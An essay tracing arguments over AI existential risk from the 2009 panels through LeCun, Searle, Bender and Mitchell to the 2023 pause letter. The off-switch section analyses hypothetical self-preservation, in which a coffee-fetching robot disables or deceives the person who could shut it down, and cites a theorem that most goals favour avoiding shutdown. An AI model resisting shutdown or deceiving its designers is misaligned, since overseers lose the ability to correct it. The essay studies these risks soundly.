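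The claim that safety research was premature is harder to answer. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote, compared designing safety mechanisms for general AI in 2015 to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". His comparison implies a low value for the last factor in the formula for priority, the share of the harm that work done now could avert. A method developed in 2017 is at least a partial counterexample. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by long-term safety, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose the better of two short clips about 900 times. Companies later used the same method to turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions. The method does not solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and it helped to sell products, but it did carry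 over to systems that nobody had designed in 2017.

### The One Hundred Year Study and Etzioni's poll

The 2009 panel led to a much longer project at Stanford, in which a new panel assesses the field every five years (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Seventeen experts wrote the first report, AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Five of them, including Etzioni and the chair, Peter Stone, had also sat on the 2009 panel, so the two panels' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

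The 2016 panel saw no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built a machine with its own long-term goals and intent, and the panel thought it unlikely that anybody would soon. It described existing AI as specialised systems that each took years of research and careful construction. It expected new techniques to arrive gradually, which would help people adapt. It also expected people to concentrate on what machines did less well, such as complex reasoning and creative expression.

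This was a sensible forecast for the years to 2030, given the AI of 2016. The panel went much further in its overview, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". It gave no argument for "probably even possible", and the claim fits poorly with its own account of intelligence. The panel held that a pocket calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. If so, it is hard to see why machines could not exceed human intelligence.

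Language models soon broke the pattern of building one system for each application. According to a notice on the page of Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the study's third panel found in November 2026 a technology that had "outrun both expectations and governance".

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to measure what experts thought. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has honored for a long record of significant work. The only question was when the fellows thought "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty of them, or 41 percent, replied.

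| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that about 92 percent of the fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline of his *MIT Technology Review* article said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Some of the fellows' comments, which BioEdge reproduces, fit that headline better than others. One fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

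The headline drew a conclusion about danger from a survey question about dates. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell made this objection a few weeks later in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither man regarded superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same figures would support the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

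Bostrom surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 replied, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but Bostrom did ask them about danger directly.

Their main argument was that a long delay does not make a risk small. Most of the damage from climate change also lay more than 25 years away, and few people thought that was a reason to ignore it. As a rough calculation, if superintelligence had a 7.5 percent chance of arriving within 25 years, and a 15 percent chance of a bad outcome if it did, the chance of a bad outcome in that period would be 0.075 × 0.15, or about 1 in 90, without counting any later risk. Both numbers are only illustrative, since the share of experts who choose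 a date is not the probability of that date.

Yampolskiy's point about how long safety methods may take to develop also applies here. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made it, predicting human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did but arguing that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. On those assumptions, an answer of "more than 25 years" is a reason to begin. Etzioni would have needed to show that the work could be done quickly or that there would be plenty of warning, and his poll was not evidence for either.

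Dafoe and Russell's historical example was weaker. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible. But people remember it because Rutherford was wrong, so it tells us little about how often experts make such mistakes.

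Etzioni published a short response in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, defended his poll as unique data, and said of the remaining disagreement that time would tell.

### What they wanted the field to do instead

The researchers who thought superintelligence too distant did not think AI harmless. They had their own lists of problems:

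- The 2009 panel wanted research on privacy, on software that can explain its reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly, and on who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly. It also worried about machines that display emotions they do not have, and about criminals or hostile governments who might build computer viruses that study their victims before acting.
- Ng wanted AI developers to take responsibility for the jobs their products would displace, and he hoped that online courses would be part of the answer. (He had co-founded Coursera, which provides them.) On Quora he complained that fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".
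- The 2016 panel wanted every level of government to acquire technical expertise in AI. It wanted more money for research on AI's effects on society, and an end to legal obstacles to work on fairness, security and privacy, such as laws against computer hacking that might stop outsiders from examining a company's system.

These were good priorities, and the passage on viruses looks prescient. Someone worried about loss of control would also have asked for several of them, since transparent reasoning, smooth handover and verified behaviour would all help people to correct a powerful system, whatever the reason for developing them. But none of the lists included the possibility that a system might have a reason to resist correction, and a researcher who worked only from these lists would not have looked for it.

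### The Chinese Room

Etzioni also made an argument that does not depend on when superintelligence might arrive. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI is wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". In his view, a system can be very good at solving problems without having any aims of its own. The philosopher John Searle took a much more radical view, that a computer has no aims because it has no mental life at all.

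In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle attacked "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for testing theories of the mind. To argue against strong AI, he asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing that the man lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. Both handle symbols by their shape (syntax) without access to their meaning (semantics).

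The usual objection is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and characters understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this begs the question, because the memorised rules might amount to a second mind that the man has no access to. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that a machine could think. He claimed that running a program is not enough, and that a thinking machine would need physical powers equivalent to the brain's.

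Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Readers tend to overlook this premise, but it matters most for the question of danger, because it means his argument places no limit on what a machine could do. Dreyfus had predicted that programs would fail at ordinary language, so their later success counts against him but not against Searle, who had assumed such success from the start.

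### Searle on Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle applied the argument to *Superintelligence* in *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that computation in a machine is like money, which exists only because people treat it in a certain way, and unlike mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks of them. In his view, a laptop contains changing voltages that count as arithmetic or chess only because conscious people interpret them that way. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that there is therefore no real danger of their killing us all on their own. Searle still saw a danger from human misuse, since a person could easily program robots to kill everyone in sight.

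Searle anticipated the reply that only behaviour matters. He agreed that nobody needs to care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane, drive a car or win at chess. But he wrote that fearing malicious machines makes sense only if their malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

That step fails because the fear never depended on malice. Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied that Searle had things backwards and that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google's engineers worked hard on the safety of their self-driving cars without supposing that the cars might be malicious. Hibbard also described a subtler failure, in which a machine built to win people's approval does so by changing the people, because that is the easiest way. Dafoe and Russell described the general risk without relying on psychology. It comes from setting to work "an optimization process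 more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". Such a process predicts the result of each available action and takes the one that scores highest on the measure people gave it. A chess program likewise takes its opponent's queen without wanting to win in Searle's sense. If the measure omits something people care about, nothing directs the process to protect it.

So harm requires competence and a badly specified goal. Searle's argument, even if entirely correct, rules out neither. To conclude that unconscious machines are safe, he would need to show that they cannot reliably choose effective actions in new situations, but the Chinese Room assumes that they can, at least in conversation. A participant in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* noted that Searle's review supports the stronger claim mainly by comparing human thought with a spell-checker on a laptop. A spell-checker's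 lack of motives does not show that no program could pursue a goal in the sense Bostrom's argument requires.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had attacked in the same review, agreed with him that digital systems cannot think or know, but ranked the risks differently. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi described these systems as no cleverer than a toaster. He thought the pressing problem was that they outperform people at more and more tasks anyway, because people keep rebuilding the world to suit them. In The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman also accepted that computers have no psychology. He worried instead about the human habit of treating them as though they did, much the same thing that had disturbed Weizenbaum about ELIZA.

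### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

By the end of the decade, the argument from mindlessness had become more scientific, relying on evolution instead of consciousness. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that people fear a robot uprising because they confuse intelligence with a will to power. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the idea in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* in September 2019.

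LeCun and Zador argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because they are primates, and intelligence helped their ancestors rise within the group. Intelligence is only a means of pursuing goals, and natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing as instincts. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador suggested that the urge to dominate correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence.

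They ranked new kinds of warfare, failures in life-critical systems, greater inequality, and job losses above the risk of an accidental takeover. On jobs, they cited an estimate that AI might eventually displace 47 percent of those in the United States. They wrote that even in the worst case, the robots would remain under human command.

The evolutionary argument is a good reply to *The Terminator*, but not to Wiener or Bostrom, who had not claimed that machines would inherit an instinct. It also does not refute instrumental convergence, which does not depend on such an instinct. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter made this objection, and Russell joined the discussion with his example of a robot that fetches coffee.

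### Would the robot let someone switch it off?

Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, with probability p, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If a delivered coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p when it ignores the button and 1 when it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for any p above zero, even though nobody has given the robot a fear of death or any hostility.

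LeCun understood the argument but thought it relevant only to a fantasy world in which people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet foolish enough to give it a moronic objective without safeguards. He argued that a robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering its coffee, that designers would include penalties for harmful behaviour and could add new ones as problems emerged, and that any machine is physically vulnerable. If one did go wrong, he thought a second machine built solely to stop it would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

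LeCun is right that penalties work in the toy problem. If the penalty for pressing the button is larger than 1, the robot will never press it. Russell's objection concerns what happens outside the toy problem. The robot might lock the door, hide the switch or talk the person out of using it, and a penalty works only for the methods the designer has thought of. The better a machine is at finding such methods, the more of them the designer will have missed. LeCun's armed guardian machine has the same problem, because somebody has to specify its objective too.

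Russell took the coffee problem seriously and preferred to address it by changing the robot's design. He and his colleagues had studied a robot that is unsure whether its plan is what the person wants. Suppose it gives a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth +1 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −1. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it lets the person switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6, because the bad cases now count as zero. The robot does better by not disabling its off switch. This result depends on the person judging correctly and the robot remaining unsure, and nobody has shown how to guarantee either in a large trained system.

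Zador made a different, rather underrated objection. He argued that disabling people may solve the robot's problem but is a strange solution to expect, much as 642 and −638 would be a strange answer to someone who asks for two numbers that add up to 4. People retaliate, so attacking them is risky, and a machine strong enough not to fear retaliation would have many gentler ways to protect its switch. Russell's example shows that self-protection can be optimal, but not how often it would be or what form it would take. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, most goals do make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Their theorem applies to perfect decision-makers and leaves open what a system will learn from actual training. Zador's objection is also less reassuring than he might have wished, because a robot that permanently protects its own switch,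 however gently, is already out of control.

The participants came closest to real evidence when they discussed Facebook. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped selecting posts to maximise clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell responded that Facebook's software was not very intelligent but reached billions of people, and that its designers had given it the wrong objective, the mistake LeCun thought only a fool would make. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects once they appeared, as societies do with laws and contracts.

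Both descriptions are accurate. Competent people do choose bad objectives for powerful systems, and in this case they could still change them. LeCun thought everyone could accept that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. The participants still disagreed about whether a future system might be capable enough to prevent the update. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, tried to mediate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not, given the stakes. He also worried that even if good safeguards existed, some greedy or careless person might leave them out.

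By then the dispute was about how likely harm would be if AI had the capability, but LeCun also questioned whether that capability was near. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes him as saying that until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous systems of non-trivial intelligence, people in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". He pointed out that the AI of the day learned in advance and then carried out its task without pursuing any objective. That was fair in 2019, though by 2026 companies were routinely giving AI agents goals that took hours of independent work. LeCun later built the point into a technical case against language models, but in 2019 he used it to support his argument that safeguards are easy, which was supposed to hold however soon the machines arrived.

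LeCun's confidence was extreme. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites him as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. Several defences that would each probably work can justify a low estimate, but they can justify an estimate of effectively zero only if they fail independently, and a machine able to deceive its designers might defeat several at once.

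### Skepticism as a political tool

LeCun worked for Facebook and Ng for Baidu, and both companies stood to lose from heavy regulation of AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) whether doubts about superintelligence might serve such interests, as doubts about the harm from smoking had served tobacco companies and doubts about global warming had served oil companies. He thought most of the skepticism he saw was honest intellectual debate, but he was concerned that AI companies might come to have a strong profit motive for playing down the danger. He expected that a campaign to do so would succeed, because the subject is inherently uncertain and a company could find plenty of sincere skeptics to quote.

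The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies spread doubt when they already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas in 2018 nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence. A company that emphasised the uncertainty would have been accurate. Baum observes, more usefully, that an honest argument can serve political ends its author never intended. Whatever the panels' motives, anyone who wanted less regulation could use the 2009 panel's proposal to publicise the low likelihood of disaster, or the 2016 panel's warning that fear and suspicion could slow AI down.

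Motive is a poor guide to whether the arguments were sound. Searle had no AI product to protect, yet he dismissed the danger more firmly than Ng, who allowed that some AI might turn evil in a few hundred years.

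## 2020 to 2023: language models said to lack understanding, and the harms put first

Searle's thought experiment assumed a machine whose answers are as good as a native speaker's. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller denied that training on text alone could produce such a machine. They were objecting to a growing habit in their field of reporting that language models "understand" or "comprehend" what they process.

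Their argument depends on two definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language directly, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers want to get across. M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to work out that the speaker wants them to open a particular window in the room. A system trained only to predict text gets vast numbers of expressions but never an intent, so Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it gets.

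They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that about similar-sounding projects. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help her, though she may die before she suspects that it is not B.

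Bender and Koller also cited research finding that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that English-learning infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from recordings. These findings are good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about machines, which train on far more words than any child hears and need not learn in the same way.

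In an appendix they tried the problem on OpenAI's GPT-2, giving it the start of a story in which a man with only some sticks is running from a bear and asks a survivalist what to do. In one of the five continuations the survivalist told him to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another to hold the sticks over his head until his heart stopped. They also had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

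### What later models did with the prompts

By the time Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which had the same training task as GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger. The blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of their prompts through it. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the dispute, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some extra prompting, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Today's chatbots do both without extra prompting.

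Arithmetic was a poor choice of example, because numbers are nearly all structure. A learner that has read many correct sums and must predict the answer to a new one does best by working out how addition works, which it can do without seeing any objects counted. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, extends the idea to the octopus itself. Because the octopus lives in the sea, it could notice that certain words on the cable follow the tides, and then prefer the simplest theory that explains the pattern. That is arguably cheating, since the tides are not text, but conversations that mention physical constants might provide similar evidence.

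The prediction about arithmetic was wrong, but the claim about meaning is much harder to refute, partly because it is so modest. Bender and Koller held that a system trained only on form would fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test, and passing any number of particular tests cannot disprove that. GPT-3 may also have recalled park rangers' advice about bears without working anything out. *To Dissect an Octopus* makes both points but also warns skeptics against a "grand excuse" that lets them discount every success. Anyone who discounts the successes has reason to discount GPT-2's failures too, because GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, and a story about a bear need not continue with good advice.

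The argument's definitions exclude today's chatbots anyway. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from other kinds of training, such as examples that specify how one sentence relates to another. Companies now also train their models on people's judgements of answers, on images and on the results of running code, which carry information about what people want or how the world responds.

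A model may need very little of this extra information. *To Dissect an Octopus* imagines an octopus that has learned, from text alone, where every colour word falls between light and dark, warm and cool, saturated and washed out. It does not know what any of these words refer to. When it swims ashore, A shows it those three contrasts. It can now pick out lavender, a colour nobody has shown it, so it must have learned a good part of the word's meaning while still underwater. Bender agreed in the discussion that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle take a system a long way. Once she grants that, the argument gives little reason to expect that any particular ability will remain unattainable.

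### The risks in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The view that language models lack understanding entered the debate about safety mainly through Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system for stitching together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Timnit Gebru then co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Google asked its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Baum had worried that AI companies might play down superintelligence to protect their profits, but the paper Google objected to was about energy use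 and biased text.

Most of the risks described in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) do not come from a lack of understanding, although the title suggests that they do. The first is energy use. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one unusually expensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. David Patterson and colleagues at Google, who knew how the company had run the procedure, calculated later that year that the estimate was about 88 times the real figure. Energy use is still a concern, and it grows with capability, because people run a useful model far more often than a useless one. Financial cost also rises with capability. In machine translation, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard measure of quality cost about $150,000 in computing, which shuts out poorer universities and makes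 it harder to serve smaller languages.

Biased training data would also remain a problem for a model that understood it. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make the bias worse. The developers of one large dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography but also pages by and for gay people. A model picks up stereotypes from such text and may repeat them or produce outright abuse. Developers can more easily teach a capable model to avoid slurs, but understanding language doesn't stop people from being prejudiced, and a more capable model will be given more decisions to make. Bender and colleagues were especially concerned about models that help classify people or documents, because neither the user nor the people affected can see the bias.

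Two related risks concern the size of the datasets. First, nobody can document so much text after it has been collected, so nobody can trace a harm to its cause. Second, a model trained on old text keeps repeating attitudes that society has abandoned, a problem called "value-lock". Neither risk depends on whether the model understands anything. Value-lock matters more as models are used more widely, but retraining them more often reduces it.

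Bender and colleagues themselves noted that the right prompts can make a model reproduce personal information from its training data, a risk that doesn't depend on how coherent the model's text seems. Larger models were more vulnerable to this than smaller ones.

Deliberate misuse gets worse as models improve. Bender and colleagues cited an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such posts so that a potential recruit would feel surrounded by like-minded people, and a model that wrote better would recruit more effectively. They also mentioned users who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", but their premise led them to underrate this danger. They gave the example of tax avoidance and supposed that users would know the answers were not credible and would treat them only as clues for further searching. If the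 answers are correct, the model is a competent adviser, and people may ask it about much more harmful things than tax avoidance.

A few of the risks do depend on models making mistakes. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Such errors are hard to notice when the translation is fluent. Better models make fewer of them, though people may also check less. Trusting a model's text is also less likely to harm readers if the text is usually right. But there is still no speaker accountable for it, which Bender and colleagues thought was at the root of many of the harms.

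Misdirected research is the risk that depends most on the parrot thesis. Bender and colleagues argued that their field was being led "down the garden path", working on models that beat tests of understanding without understanding anything. They had evidence from one test of reasoning, where a model's good performance fell to chance once researchers changed the questions so that it could no longer rely on telltale words. But their judgement about where capable systems would come from now looks wrong, since the systems of 2026 grew out of the approach they wanted the field to back away from.

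"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss loss of control, as one would expect if language models only mimic text and have no plans of their own. Some of its remedies would still suit that risk. For example, Bender and colleagues recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines, before starting a project, that it has failed and works out why.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, made a broader case that people overestimate progress towards general AI. (She is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, not the Margaret Mitchell whom Google fired.) She blamed four fallacies:

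1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell borrowed a reply from Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who said this was like thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.
2. Easy things are easy and hard things are hard. For machines it is often the reverse. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains, but charades would have been far harder for their program.
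3. Researchers use "wishful mnemonics". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that someone who names part of a program UNDERSTAND begs the question, and suggested calling it G0034 to see whether anyone is still convinced. Mitchell found the same fault in tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", which headline writers took at their word when a model beat the human score.
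4. Intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cited evidence from neuroscience and psychology that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, which AI researchers mostly ignore.

Mitchell's warning about names is still good advice. Her argument against the first fallacy has held up worst, at least as applied to GPT-3, because GPT-3's direct successors are far more general than it was. Her argument about the second has a mixed record. Her examples of what is hardest for machines included both holding a conversation and walking down a crowded sidewalk, and conversation turned out to be much easier.

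Mitchell's view of existential risk followed from her argument about the fourth fallacy. Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent system was told to restore the carbon dioxide in the air to its old level and decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that he and Bostrom were imagining a machine with superhuman intelligence and no common sense. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" existing without them.

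This argument is about people, and Mitchell concluded only that it is "not at all clear" whether these attributes can be separated. That supports uncertainty about Russell's scenario more than dismissal of it. Common sense would also not be enough to prevent the disaster. A con man understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them. Her premise might even imply a greater danger. If high intelligence comes with desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy", a superintelligence would have the reasons to resist being switched off that LeCun and Zador had said machines would lack.

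### The pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. The signatories included Russell, Bengio and Elon Musk, as well as Gary Marcus, a leading skeptic about language models. They asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us.

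The letter's first footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Its listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had not argued this, and they published a reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic text and images so that people can recognise them. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and drew attention to imaginary digital minds. They thought the real harms came from companies that exploited workers, took other people's data, spread synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws to make those companies open about their systems and answerable for the results.

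The two groups disagreed less about what to do than their tone suggests. In 2021 Bender and colleagues had urged their field to back away from ever larger language models, and the letter demanded a halt to larger models. They disagreed about who posed the threat. The letter's critics held that machines do nothing by themselves, so talk of powerful minds lets the people who build and sell them escape responsibility. That is a fair point about a chatbot that slanders somebody. It would not hold for a system that acted against its developers' wishes, but the critics thought no such system was coming.

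Their charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms was not new. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories about superintelligence might crowd out more pressing issues. After the letter, it became the standard objection. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line and argues against it. Clegg's argument for Meta also depended on the premise that such talk is a distraction. This is an empirical claim, and hardly anybody had tested it in 2023.

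### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they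 would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly, by 0.18 points. All the groups in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

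One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

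Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which studies public opinion from the campaigners' perspective. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. If so, talk of extinction has not captured the public's attention.

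But the distraction claim was also about funders, legislators and researchers, who have to choose among risks. Someone filling in a rating scale can call every risk serious, while a foundation with $10 million to give away cannot spend the same dollar on audits for bias and on research into loss of control. Legislators have limited time for hearings, and a doctoral student picks one topic for several years. Reactions to five headlines read in a single sitting are weak evidence about any of these choices. Testing the claim where it matters most would mean following grants, research topics and legislation over several years and estimating what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Such a study might even find that alarm about one risk brings in money for both. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"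 come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Bender, Gebru and Mitchell after the letter

Bender still holds that language models understand nothing. In *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call them "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat "AI" itself as a marketing term. They liken people who promise utopia to people who predict extinction, because both tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful and cannot be stopped. They advise readers to ask who benefits from each product, to refuse it where they can and to ridicule the hype. Their case is strong where an institution replaces people with a system that cannot do the work. In 2023, for example, an American charity for people with eating disorders closed its helpline, then had to withdraw its chatbot for giving advice on losing weight. Their case is weaker where the system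 can do the work, because the people it replaces are still harmed even though their employer was not deceived.

Such cases have become more common. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used models from the AI company Anthropic to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used Bender's phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and many people on social media missed the irony and scolded him for insulting the models. Bender can still call the models parrots, because a proof does not refute a definition of meaning, but no one can now infer from that label what the models are unable to do.

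Melanie Mitchell has moved further. In a public debate in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI does not pose an existential threat. Her research has since focused on how models get their answers. In 2025 she and her colleagues tested several models on puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. When the puzzles were in text form, some models gave as many correct answers as people did. But when asked to state the rule, the models relied on superficial features of the grids and missed the intended idea more often than people did. This is a more careful claim than the one she made in 2021, because it allows that a machine can match people's results. It matters for safety because a system that gets correct answers by relying on superficial features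 may fail without warning when conditions change, and people are more likely to rely on a system as it becomes more capable.

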